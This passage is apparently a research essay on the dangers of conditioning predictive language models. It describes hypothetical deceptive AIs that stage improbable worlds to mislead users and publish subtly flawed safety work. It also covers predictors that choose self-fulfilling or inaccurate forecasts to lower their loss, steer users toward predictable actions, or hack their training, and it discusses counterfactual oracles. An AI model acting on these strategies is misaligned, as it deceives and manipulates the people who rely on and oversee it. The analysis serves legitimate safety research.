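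The acceptable risk depends on the alternatives. Lucassen's rule is that the condition's probability, c, should never be lower than the odds of a manipulative AI multiplied by the odds that some other plan succeeds. With q at 0.001, the odds of getting a natural world are about 1,000c to 1. If another plan has a 20% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 4, the forecast is the better choice only if c is above 1 in 4,000. If the other plan has a 90% chance, or odds of 9 to 1, c has to be above 9 in 1,000.

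Lucassen advises staying well away from this limit. With the 20% plan, a user at the limit would accept an 80% chance of reading a deceptive AI's work. The rule also assumes that an answer from a natural world always leads to success, but honest researchers could be wrong.

The limit is stricter for more distant forecasts. The table counts only an AI that already exists, but in a forecast several years ahead, one could arise before then and produce what the user asked to see. If it could do so whenever it arose, the relevant prior would be 1 − (1 − q)(1 − h)^T instead of q. With the same illustrative figures, this prior grows from 0.1% to almost 10% in five years. A condition with a natural probability of 1% would then carry a risk of 91%, compared with 9% in the table. Hubinger and colleagues likewise say that the further ahead a forecast looks, the less improbable a condition has to be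 to make the model predict a deceptive AI.

### Why a simulated AI would mislead people outside its world

The AI in the simulated world does not exist, but its motives matter because an accurate forecast has to take them into account.

When a request is for something from the distant future, an AI needs only ordinary motives to deceive. An AI seeking power in 2050 could have good reason to mislead researchers of its own time, for example by publishing safety work with a subtle flaw, and an accurate forecast of that work would reproduce the flaw in the present. An improbable request requires a stranger motive, because the AI has to arrange what the user asks to see. It has to care about people outside its own world and anticipate what they will ask for.

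Lucassen illustrates this with a story about an AI that has secretly taken over its world and makes the humans there spend a thousand years on fake alignment research. The AI has whole galaxies to use, so a thousand years is a small sacrifice. It expects people in worlds without it to want to simulate a world that did a thousand years of research. If they end up simulating its world, they will copy code that the AI wrote, and its influence will spread to theirs.

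Lucassen mentions three kinds of reasoning that could lead an AI to do this. It might believe that it could be in a simulation, however realistic its surroundings. It might accept "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the idea that an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will choose, so they can benefit one another without contact. Or it might reason like people who would pay in the "counterfactual mugging" thought experiment, where a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks for money if it lands tails. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid out a larger sum, but only to someone it predicted would pay on tails. An agent that pays is acting for the sake of an outcome that did not happen, and an AI that reasons this way might try to influence worlds where it never arose.

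Jose is less sure that such an AI would act on these ideas. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* notes that people often discuss whether we live in a simulation but rarely change their behavior because of it. An AI in a world built around an improbable condition might have stronger evidence than we do, since its history would look suspiciously unlikely. Jose concludes that the possibility of the AI acting on this evidence is too real to dismiss. He adds that the AI might behave well until it recognized a request that mattered in the outside world, such as one for an alignment solution, in which case its good behavior in earlier forecasts would offer little reassurance.

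Hubinger and colleagues say the danger exists as long as some deceptive AIs think this way and the model's predictions reflect this. But the proportion matters, because q should count only the AIs that would try to shape the page in question. If one deceptive AI in ten would try, a q of 0.001 falls to 0.0001, and a condition with a natural probability of 1 in 1,000 carries a 9% risk instead of 50%.

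A predictive model does not have to be superintelligent to give a harmful answer. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a human alignment researcher trying to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do. Trusting that person's advice would be very unwise, and they think hundreds of such people could endanger humanity. To attempt a similar imitation, a model only has to understand that malign AIs could exist and might try to do dangerous things.

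Lucassen deliberately errs on the side of caution by assuming, for the sake of analysis, that reading a deceptive AI's predicted work is always disastrous, as do Hubinger and colleagues. A weak imitation of a deceptive AI is presumably less dangerous than a strong one, because readers would probably catch many of a mediocre model's deceptions. Still, a proposal with a hidden flaw is easier to write than one that works, so a model might produce convincing false solutions before it could produce a true one.

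### A religion or an AI

In the comments on Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models*, readers argued about how a model would explain an improbable world. One pointed out that the simulated researchers would probably want to run simulations too, which led to the question of what a world that had outlawed simulations would look like.

One participant guessed that a world without advanced AI would have a powerful religion that distrusts computers. Such a world would be odd, but its researchers could still solve alignment. Another participant thought it more likely that a deceptive AI had taken over a couple of years earlier and was putting the world through "a bunch of weird dances" so that people would simulate it and give it a chance to copy itself into their world.

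The second participant gave two reasons. One was an argument about the Solomonoff prior, an idealized prediction method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The other was that a future very unlikely to follow from our present world gets a larger share of its probability from other pasts. We assume that our present is safe, but in some of those pasts an AI has already taken control. This participant preferred to simulate only worlds that are reasonably probable given the present.

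The writer replied that a preference for short descriptions is irrelevant, because a language model gets its prior from an enormous amount of training data. The writer also asked why an AI staging events should be more likely than people happening to do something strange, and the exchange ended there.

The reply answers the first reason but not the second. The formula in terms of q and c doesn't depend on the length of programs, and a model with any reasonable prior would have to make the same comparison. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, similarly holds that a more general argument can replace the Solomonoff one. But the point about other pasts doesn't show that the AI is the better explanation, since the rise of a powerful religion would be an unusual past too. The comparison depends on how likely each one is, and on whether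 an AI that could stage any history would choose one without simulations. The AI's choice of history also matters when users ask for a world where nobody uses the model.

### Whether the AI would match the condition

The table assumes that a deceptive AI always produces what the user asks for. Let p be the probability that it does. The risk becomes

qp / (qp + (1 − q)c)

With q at 0.001 and c at 0.01, lowering p from 1 to 0.1 cuts the risk from 9% to 1%. If p is lower than c, the observation is evidence against a deceptive AI. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their limit on safe conditions falls in proportion to p.

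A commenter on Lucassen's post proposed using this to make requests safer. A user could think of ten equally useful conditions and choose one at random. The AI could then only guess which one, with a one-in-ten chance of being right. The commenter suggested there might even be a thousand weather patterns that would each push the simulated world's politics in a useful direction.

The response used a small example to explain why choosing at random is probably no better than making a less specific request. Suppose there are four useful events, of which only one can happen, and each has a natural probability of 1/8. If the user picks one at random, the AI guesses correctly with probability 1/4. That is twice the natural probability, so the odds of a deceptive AI double. If the user instead asks for a world in which any one of the four happens, the natural probability is 1/2 and the AI can always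 arrange it, so the odds also double. The commenter accepted this argument, although the person who gave the example wanted a more rigorous proof before abandoning the idea.

The example still assumes that the AI knows which four events the user has in mind. That is plausible if its world split from ours recently and it can study the same people, but less so after centuries of separate history. People in different worlds may also ask for incompatible things, and an AI can stage only one course of events. But almost anyone interested in alignment would want to see a full solution, so an AI would hardly need to guess that request. The assumption that p is near one is therefore most plausible for the requests that matter most.

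The formula may also overstate the risk if c is too low. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model asked for unusually good research in the present might infer that the field is further along than it seemed. The condition would then be less surprising and would call for a strange explanation less. For example, suppose a full solution this year has a natural probability of 1 in 100,000 if the field is where people think it is. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the field is secretly far ahead, in which case a solution has a 10% chance of appearing. That possibility raises c about elevenfold, but with q at 0.001, the risk falls only from 99% to 90%. Milder explanations make the request safe only if their probability is high compared with q.

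It is also unclear whether real models weigh explanations this way. In the comments on *The Case for Predictive Models*, one commenter still considered a predictor's imitation of a deceptive AI "a huge and important problem". Another thought the plan needed models to generalize almost exactly as the theory of conditioning describes, and considered this unlikely. If the second commenter is right, the formulas are a poor guide to the danger, but users also lose their main reason to expect careful conditions to give them the world they asked for.

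### Whether the training data comes from a simulation

So far the deceptive AI has been inside the world that the model predicts. A model might also give some probability to its training data coming from a simulation. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, it could then predict that the people running the simulation will suddenly alter the world. A future AI could exploit this by running many simulations of the model to influence its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues call this problem anthropic capture, after anthropic reasoning, which concerns what observers should conclude from their own existence and observations.

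The worry is older than language models. *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a superintelligence that simulates many AIs similar to ours, so our AI cannot tell whether it is one of them. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains how this could affect the Solomonoff prior. The shortest program that predicts our observations might describe another universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. If they want to influence our actions, they have an incentive to alter the simulation to change our predictions.

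Others have questioned this argument. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, nostalgebraist objects that the inhabitants of a universe described by a program therefore can't strictly use the prior or simulate anyone who does. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take the argument more seriously because the Solomonoff prior does not predict that its own calculations run on a physical computer. But he notes that the argument requires the other universe to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a great deal of computing power, and its inhabitants to care strongly about influencing other universes. The hypothesis also loses probability each time an expected intervention fails to happen. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably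 not malign in practice.

For a language model, the possibility adds a second limit besides the one set by q. Let s be the prior probability that the data comes from a simulation whose operators would produce whatever the user asks for. If the two possibilities exclude each other, q + s replaces q in the formula. With q, s and c all at 0.001, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. Asking about an earlier period could reduce q, since a deceptive AI is less likely to have existed then, but it wouldn't change s. Even if q fell to almost zero, the risk in this example would still be about 50%.

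Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any choice of conditions could solve this, because whatever the user asks to observe could also happen in a simulation. A model would help if it treated its "camera" as one particular physical process, the actual collection of data on Earth. A simulated camera would then be a different camera, and the model would not be predicting what it shows. A model that instead allowed for every process that could have produced its data would include simulations. Training might not favor including them, since doing so does not improve a model's score, but it could be a side effect of a very general method of prediction. Hubinger and colleagues think that telling with confidence which kind of model one has would probably require tools for examining its internal workings.

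Hudson points out that this threat is not unique to predictive models. Its size, s, is also much harder to estimate than q, because it depends on what unknown simulators might want. An AI that secretly controls the internet is at least an extension of existing technology.

### Safe only if the future was already safe

Hubinger and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own proposal. Forecasts of the real future are dangerous if deceptive AIs are likely to arise in it. When such AIs are unlikely, the forecasts are probably safe, but people need them less. The method would therefore work only where things were going to go well anyway, and would not reduce the overall risk.

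In the earlier example with two possible values of h, a fifty-year forecast has a 5% risk if h is 0.1% and an 86% risk if it is 3.9%, so the forecast is more dangerous in the world that needs more help. Lucassen likewise observes that most of what makes a plan risky to simulate also makes it risky in real life.

However, a forecast need not cover the whole period people worry about. If the yearly risk h is 2%, a five-year forecast has a risk of about 10%, compared with 64% for the next fifty years in reality. Suppose that reading a deceptive forecast is as bad as a deceptive AI arising in reality. To make up for the five years of extra risk, the research in the forecast would have to reduce the real yearly risk by about a tenth over those fifty years. If it halved the yearly risk, the total risk would fall from 64% to 45%, including the risk from reading the forecast. Nobody knows whether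 five years of research would help that much, but the method can be worthwhile even if the long-term future is dangerous.

Lucassen points to another difference between simulating a plan and carrying it out. The simulated researchers only have to write a solution down, even if their world can no longer use it, so a plan that would be terrible in reality can be a good one to simulate. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that users have to ask for a world where deceptive AI is less likely than in the real future. The condition that describes this world must also be probable enough that a deceptive AI does not become the best explanation for it.

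## What happens when the forecast is part of the world it describes

Even if a user finds a request that makes deceptive AI unlikely in the simulated world, that world probably still contains predictive models, and the researchers writing for the forum in 2050 may consult them. If they do, their posts will depend on those models' outputs. To forecast a post, the present model then has to estimate the output of a later model, which was itself predicting a world full of people who consult models.

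A forecast can also change the future it describes by influencing the user. Somebody who reads a forecast of the 2050 forum will probably act on it, perhaps by funding the approaches it describes as successful. The people who write the real forum in 2050 will then have been influenced by the forecast, so an accurate forecast has to account for its own effects.

### Predictions that change the outcome

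Human forecasters have the same problem. In *Capital Markets and Oracles*, Levmore (2026) gives the example of the US Federal Reserve predicting a recession. Businesses respond by building fewer factories, which makes a recession more likely, even if it would not have happened otherwise. Other predictions help prevent what they predict, and Levmore notes that it is often hard to know which effect to expect. Sometimes the forecaster hopes to be wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of machine learning research, gives the example of predicting a patient's illness early enough to prevent it.

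Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction, after a term in the philosophy of language for statements that change the world instead of describing it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a two-step cycle in which developers fit a model to data, and people's responses to the model then change the data it was supposed to fit.

Let p be the probability that a forecaster announces for some event, and let f(p) be the event's true probability once people have reacted to the announcement. The forecast is accurate if

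p = f(p)

A value of p that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point. For example, a forecaster might publicly announce the probability of a stock market crash. If the announced probability is below 50%, most investors stay calm and the true probability is 30%. If it is 50% or more, enough investors sell that the true probability rises to 95%. The fixed points are 30% and 95%, the only two forecasts that are exactly right once announced.

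Some situations have no fixed point. Suppose a road has an 80% chance of a traffic jam when the forecast is below 50%, but only a 20% chance when the forecast is 50% or higher, because many drivers then stay at home. Any forecast announced will be wrong. This can happen only because the drivers' reaction changes abruptly at 50%. If the actual probability changes continuously with the forecast, there is always at least one fixed point.

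### Ways to end the recursion

A model that simulated a model simulating a model, and so on, would never finish, so it needs a way to stop. It could simulate a few levels and then roughly guess what the last model would say. In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Jose reports that GPT-3 seemed, in preliminary tests, to draw on a general idea of how people react to its output. He thinks stronger models will most likely simulate a series of copies of themselves, each cruder than the one before.

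The forecast then depends on the guess at the lowest level. In the crash example, a guess of 45% leads to a forecast of 30%, and a guess of 55% leads to 95%. In the traffic example, a guess of 80% at the lowest level gives 20% one level up and 80% at the next, so the forecast also depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even. This isn't necessarily dangerous, but users wouldn't know which guess or how many levels the model had used.

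A model could also ignore its own influence and describe what would happen if nobody saw its answer. A counterfactual oracle, which is scored only when its answer is not read, has an incentive to do this. If investors stay calm without a forecast, such a model would forecast a 30% chance of a crash, and this would turn out to be accurate. The same model would be badly wrong about the traffic jam. Jose points out that this approach could also make a model worse at predicting a future in which everyone uses it.

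The remaining possibility, which Jose considers the most dangerous, is that the model searches directly for a fixed point, a forecast that would still be accurate after it was announced. A model that samples likely continuations and discards those its own answer would falsify stays fairly close to the ordinary course of events. A model that finds a consistent forecast some other way might settle on a strange future, as long as announcing that future would bring it about.

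These approaches can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a LessWrong post by John Maxwell, describes several ways a model could reach a fixed point by accident. In a stack of simulations, each level predicts how the world would respond to the prediction from the level below, which may bring the answer closer to a fixed point. This can also happen if the operators keep asking the same question and the model has access to its previous answers.

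Maxwell's other route requires only that the model believe some predictor is very reliable. The model might draft a story about the future in which an important person consults this predictor. If the prediction in the story turns out false, the story is implausible, so the model revises the prediction. The person then acts differently, which requires another revision. The model stops revising when the prediction and the events agree. The predictor could be a different system, so making the model unaware of itself would not prevent this.

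### Why accuracy favors predictable worlds

When there are several fixed points, a model that seeks accuracy is not indifferent between them. A common measure of accuracy is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and developers use this measure when they train language models on text. For the crash forecast, the expected loss is

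−f(p) · ln p − (1 − f(p)) · ln(1 − p)

| Announced chance of a crash | True chance after the announcement | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.76 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.61 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.63 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.69 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.29 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.20 |

A predictor that minimizes its loss and accounts for the effect of its announcement will announce a 95% chance of a crash. Over a hundred such occasions, this causes about 65 more crashes than announcing 30% would. Even announcing 80%, which is off by 15 points, scores much better than the accurate forecast of 30%.

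Checking the predictor's record would not expose the problem, because crashes would follow about 95% of its 95% forecasts. An observer would see an excellent forecaster in an unusually unstable market.

The model's expected loss is lower when the outcome is more certain, whether or not that outcome is a crash, because an event with a probability near 0 or 1 is easier to predict than one near 50%. If the calm market had a 2% chance of a crash instead of 30%, announcing 2% would have an expected loss of about 0.10, and the model would announce that. The more certain outcome is better for people only by luck. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives the extreme case: "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

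People's reluctance to bring about a future that looks bad offers little protection in the crash example. An investor who believes the forecast is better off selling, even though investors as a group would prefer that nobody sold. Where people can coordinate, the futures that remain possible are those that look good to the people reading about them. How a future looks to readers may be a poor test for complicated events decades away.

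A self-fulfilling forecast about the alignment forum could be undramatic. Suppose the model writes a page on which nearly all researchers have adopted a particular method. Readers who trust the forecast switch to that method, others follow them, and the forecast comes true. A forecast naming any of several other methods could have come true the same way. The method that makes the forecast most reliable might be the one that is easiest to popularize, and it might not work.

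### When the best-scoring forecast is inaccurate

In the crash example, the forecast affects the outcome only through whether it is above or below 50%, so the predictor does best by choosing a side and reporting the true probability that results. Usually people's reactions change more gradually as the forecast changes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the forecast with the best expected score is then generally not a fixed point.

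Their result concerns strictly proper scoring rules. Under such a rule, if the forecast can't affect the event, a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly what they believe. Two examples are log loss and quadratic loss, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't).

These rules no longer always reward honest forecasts once the forecast has an effect. From a fixed point, exaggerating slightly barely lowers the expected score, because the penalty for misreporting is flat near the honest answer. But the exaggeration also pushes the event's true probability a little further from 50%, which raises the expected score in proportion to the push. For a small enough exaggeration, the gain is larger than the penalty.

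Quadratic loss makes the size of the effect easy to calculate. The expected loss is p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p). Setting its derivative to zero shows that, unless the best forecast is 0% or 100%, it satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p) · (p − ½)

The error on the left equals the strength of the forecast's influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. Suppose the fixed point is 70% and each additional ten percentage points in the forecast raise the true probability by two. The best-scoring forecast is then about 77%, although the true probability given that forecast is only about 71%. Forecasting 77% instead of 70% lowers the expected loss only slightly, from 0.210 to 0.207, but a predictor optimized only for its score would still forecast 77%.

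Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this in general. For any such rule and any fixed point short of certainty, some f makes another forecast score better. This holds even when people's reactions dampen the effect of a forecast so much that only one fixed point exists. If f is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, a best-scoring forecast short of certainty has zero probability of being a fixed point.

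They illustrate the setting with a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under quadratic loss, the forecasts of 10% and 90% each have an expected loss of 0.09, so even if a model were restricted to accurate forecasts, the loss would not favor the one that leaves the bank safer. Without that restriction, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is a 100% chance of a run. The true probability is then 94.6%, and the expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.078 for the best forecast at the safe end, about 3%.

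For questions with two possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast's effect on the event has a known limit. But these rules have to make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with them might forecast well near 67% and badly near 50%. If there were several fixed points, the model would still favor either the highest or the lowest.

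With three or more possible outcomes, no strictly proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. This applies to a forum post, which is one of an enormous number of possible texts. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated reactions, the average straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. We can't infer much about a language model from this figure, because the true probabilities in these simple models always changed linearly with the forecast, but it does show that the errors are not always negligible.

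Asking what would happen under each possible response to the forecast solves only part of the problem. Fixing the response stops the forecast from influencing the outcome, but the user still has to choose a response, and the model can influence that choice. Hudson illustrates this with an example from earlier work on decision-making. A user wants a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under one plan and a 25% chance under another. If the model reports both numbers accurately, the user picks the better plan and the model's expected log loss is 0.69. If it instead gives the better plan a 20% chance, the user picks the worse one and the expected loss falls to 0.56. The false number doesn't add to the loss because the user never tries the better plan.

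### Influence without causation

In the cases so far, the model's answer could affect what happens only if it reached somebody. A model might also treat its answer as evidence about what similar models say, even if nobody reads it.

Suppose a newspaper publishes one model's forecast of a crash, while a second model, trained in nearly the same way, makes a private forecast that has no effect on the market. Both models choose between 30% and 95%, their forecasts match nine times out of ten, and investors react to the published one as before. If the private forecast is 95%, the published one is probably 95% too, so the chance of a crash is 88.5% and the private model's expected loss is 0.39. If the private forecast is 30%, the chance of a crash is 36.5% and the expected loss is 0.67. A model that calculates its expected loss this way will therefore forecast 95%.

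A model that considered only what its answer could cause would instead treat the published forecast as already settled and estimate what it was. If it gave an 80% chance that the newspaper had printed 30%, it would put the chance of a crash at 43%. Of its two options, it would then choose 30%, because the expected loss is 0.72, compared with 1.73 for 95%.

The private forecast does not cause the crash under either kind of reasoning. But if the published model reasons by correlation too, it has the same grounds for predicting 95%. Both models then predict a crash, and the published prediction causes it. This is the same reasoning as in evidential cooperation, except that the models' only objective is accuracy.

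Correlated reasoning could undermine the protection that myopia seemed to offer against a model writing text that hacks its own training process. If the model treats its output as evidence that earlier, nearly identical versions wrote the same text, it may assign a high probability to the hack having already happened. The hacked text is then the most likely continuation, so predicting it would be accurate.

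Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should consider what its choice causes or what its choice is evidence for, and a trained predictor may not follow either principle consistently. Different models' answers are likely to be correlated, as are those of copies of the same model, because developers train successive models on much of the same text and a company may use identical copies of one model to answer millions of people. Hiding a single model's answer would not remove these correlations.

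### Whether ordinary training produces such a predictor

A model could have these incentives in theory without learning to act on them. Myopia alone doesn't prevent it from learning to, because a self-fulfilling forecast improves the accuracy of the answer that contains it.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, explored the problem in a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A company builds a general-purpose prediction system, and the characters debate whether it will learn to manipulate the world through its predictions. An engineer argues that the system doesn't distinguish between its answer and the event it predicts. The probability of the event given the answer would then be the probability of the event given itself, which is always one.

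John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that a system can't use its answer while it is still computing it. He expected such a system to be a "dualist" by default, meaning that it would model itself like any other object, without identifying that object as itself. If it tried to simulate the object in detail, it might recurse forever or fall back on a crude description. Neither would lead it to choose answers because they are self-fulfilling. Maxwell offered $100 for a clear account of how this could still go wrong.

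A commenter called Bunthut won the prize with an example in which a system's predictions promote paperclips without the system recognizing itself or having paperclips as a goal. Suppose the system assumes that the box on the desk, which is actually the system itself, always makes whichever self-fulfilling prediction leads to the most paperclips. Its owner asks how likely some digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how much effort the owner puts into protecting them, which depends on the box's answer. The system predicts that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, since an owner who distrusts digital records will use more paper. It gives that probability as its answer, which proves correct and confirms its assumption about the box.

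Evan Hubinger objected to the dualist assumption. He argued that training tends to favor simple models, and that a model that already contains the machinery for making predictions would waste space by storing a separate description of that machinery in its picture of the world. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler, and would amount to the model recognizing itself. Maxwell answered that a learning system doesn't automatically know how it works, any more than people understand neuroscience because they have brains. They did not agree, and the answer may depend on how much a model's data contains about the model.

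Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, more usefully traced the disagreement to the training method. If developers train a model on a fixed collection of past events and then stop, its predictions can't have changed those events, and Finnveden agreed that it probably wouldn't learn to seek fixed points. If they instead publish its predictions, wait to see what happens and adjust the model accordingly, self-fulfilling predictions earn better scores and training can select for them. Developers might not notice that they had switched methods. Maxwell replied that he had meant only the first method.

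A comment by Vanessa Kosoy shows that a system can drift toward a self-fulfilling prediction even if it doesn't know that its predictions influence the outcome. In the example, the system predicts A or B at random each round, using the probabilities it assigns to them. B always happens when the system predicts it, and also happens 1% of the time when the system predicts A. If the system predicts B on a fraction b of rounds, B happens on a fraction b + 0.01(1 − b), which is slightly more than b. The system learns from this and predicts B slightly more often, until it predicts B every time. Language models also usually produce text by sampling according to probability, so something similar could plausibly happen to a model that keeps learning from the results of its own output.

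Demski made a similar point about a person who tends to do whatever the system predicts. The person's behavior becomes a little more regular, the system learns the pattern, and its next predictions make the behavior more regular still. This feedback leads to a fixed point even though neither the person nor the system is trying to reach one.

Most of a language model's pretraining resembles Finnveden's fixed collection. A critic in the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* argued that this training gives no incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies, because it rewards accurate prediction of the next word and not of later events. If such a model developed harmful aims, the critic expected its dangerous outputs to be likely as text but not to tend to make themselves true. Jose replied that he was not imagining a model that pursues low loss as a goal. An ordinary generative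 model still needs some way to answer when someone who will trade on its answer asks whether a stock will rise, and it might do so by solving for a fixed point.

The critic is right that the incentive is absent, but that doesn't determine what the model will do. Jose goes further in his post and says that training on existing text discourages a model from considering its influence, because doing so would make its predictions worse. That would be true of a model that wrongly estimated that it could affect an old newspaper article. But a model that correctly estimated its influence as zero would make the same prediction as one that ignored influence, and receive the same score. The training data has no cases in which the model's forecast changed the text, so training rewards neither accounting for that influence nor ignoring it. The model's behavior on a question about the future therefore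 depends on how it generalizes.

The training data does contain examples that a model might generalize from. Economists write about how markets will react to their forecasts, and people discuss what earlier language models said and what happened as a result. A model that learns to predict such writing learns something about how to reason about a forecast's effects. It could apply this to its own forecasts even if doing so never improved its score in training.

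Hudson lists this kind of generalization as one of four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence. A second is that the model searches through possible answers and picks the one with the best expected score. A third is that developers abandon the usual training methods, which adjust a model in small steps to reduce its error. The fourth is selection among finished models, for example through competition between companies. Suppose one company's model tends to predict a 30% chance of a crash and another's tends to predict 95%, and each forecasts for a separate market that reacts to its predictions. Neither model has learned to manipulate anybody, but customers comparing their records will see losses of 0.61 and 0.20, and will probably buy the second model.

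Hudson also trained small neural networks to advise a simulated user who chose among eight actions. The training procedure explicitly rewarded the networks for the effect of their predictions on the user's choice. Without a countermeasure, they became very accurate about the actions the user took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. The networks had learned to steer the user toward actions that were easy to predict.

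This shows that a network can learn such behavior when training rewards it, and that the behavior can hurt the person who relies on the predictions. It is much weaker evidence about a language model trained without this reward. In 2022, Jose suggested a more direct test, in which language models of different sizes are put in situations where their predictions would be self-fulfilling, to see whether larger models resolve them differently.

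## Why asking for a world where nobody uses the model backfires

The obvious way to keep a forecast from influencing the future it describes is to ask for a future in which nobody uses such forecasts. The user adds to the prompt that researchers never query a generative model between now and 2050, then asks for the forum page as before. If no simulated researcher reads a forecast, the model has no later forecasts to predict and no fixed point to find.

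Jermyn considered this condition in 2022 and concluded that it raises the odds of a deceptive AI. People in the simulated future will have the same reasons to query a model as its present users, so a future in which none of them ever does is very unlikely, and the model has to infer why it happened. One of the likelier explanations is that a deceptive AI is manipulating the world and keeping people away from such models. The user added the condition to keep the forecast from manipulating its readers, but the page may now come from an AI that is trying to manipulate them.

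### How improbable non-use has become

In 2022, people could only predict that these models would be widely wanted. By September 2026, OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users, and Visokay and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of web pages contained AI text. Most of this use involves chatbots and has nothing to do with forecasting the distant future. But a researcher who asks a chatbot to check a draft has queried a generative model, and the draft may end up on the forum. For nobody to use these models, people would now have to give up a tool they rely on, and a current model's training data contains a lot of evidence that they rely on it.

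This lowers c, the probability that the condition would come about without a deceptive AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a model trained in 2022 assigned a natural probability of 1 in 100 to nobody using it for five years, and that a model trained today assigns 1 in 100,000. If q is 0.001 in both cases, the risk of a deceptive AI rises from 9% to 99%.

The number of users matters too. If twenty researchers each decided independently and each had an even chance of never consulting a model, all twenty would abstain about once in a million times. Because such a coincidence is so unlikely, the model will assign more probability to a single cause that acts on everyone, such as a law, a shortage of chips, a new religion or an AI that controls what people can do.

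The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a deceptive AI would stop people from using the model. An AI in control of the world might let people keep consulting models, since corrupted models would be an easy way to influence them. Or it might shut down models that could expose it or compete with it, or stage a world without them because it expects people elsewhere to ask for one. Nobody knows how likely it would be to end the use of models, but even if the probability were one in ten, the 99% risk in the example would fall only to 91%.

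### Why a stated ban does not settle the matter

A user could try to supply an innocent explanation by adding a ban to the prompt. The two-thousand-year prompt in *Conditioning Generative Models* includes such a ban. Chips prevent computers from running unsigned software, officials scrutinize programs before signing them, and software that performs optimization gets the same kind of oversight as aircraft software. People break the ban, but no violation leads to a system with human-level abilities in any area that a chosen benchmark covers. These violations arguably make the story more believable, since two thousand years of perfect obedience would itself need explaining.

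But the model receives only records of all this. A government announcement, or a report that inspectors caught every violator, could exist whether the ban works, people secretly evade it, or a deceptive AI wrote the document.

As an illustration, let q be 0.001 again and suppose that a deceptive AI would always stage the ban. Suppose also that without such an AI, a ban has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being law by the date in question, and that one ban in ten stops people from using models. Out of a million worlds, about 100 then have a ban that works, 900 have one that people evade, and 1,000 have one that an AI staged. The user has a 5% chance of getting the intended world and a 50% chance of getting a deceptive AI.

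More evidence of compliance doesn't fix this, because it rules out careless governments much more effectively than it rules out an AI that can forge the evidence. Suppose the user adds years of clean inspection reports, which every working ban produces but only one in nine evaded bans does. That leaves 100 worlds with a working ban, 100 with an evaded one, and still 1,000 with a staged one. The chance of the intended world rises to 8%, but the chance of a deceptive AI rises to 83%.

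A commenter on the same post suggested a milder rule, under which simulated researchers could run their own simulations, but only to investigate parts of the alignment problem. Each layer of researchers would then have a smaller question than the layer above, so the recursion would eventually end. Another participant replied that a world able to run such simulations probably hasn't restricted access to AI chips carefully enough, so somebody else's unsafe AI would take it over. This participant thought it would be better for the simulated world not to have the chips at all.

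### The counterfactual oracle

Asking for a world where nobody uses these models may be unnecessary. A forecast can't directly influence anything if nobody reads it, and asking for one unread forecast is a much smaller request. The idea comes from earlier work on oracles.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, deliberately assume the worst about the oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent and cares only about its reward, and at least one of its possible answers would lead its operators to release it, which would bring the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. Their counterfactual oracle works differently:

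1. The operators ask for the value of some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle gives an answer, o.
2. With some small probability, a random event E occurs that hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero. Only afterwards do the operators read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits to see what F turns out to be, then rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

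The reward is therefore

R = I · S(F, o)

where I is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. Only the erased answers can earn anything, so the oracle does best by giving the expected value of F given E, meaning what F would be if nobody read the answer. In that situation the answer has no effect on F, so the oracle has no self-fulfilling forecasts to choose between. Escaping also earns it nothing, because by the time anybody reads an answer the oracle has already shut down.

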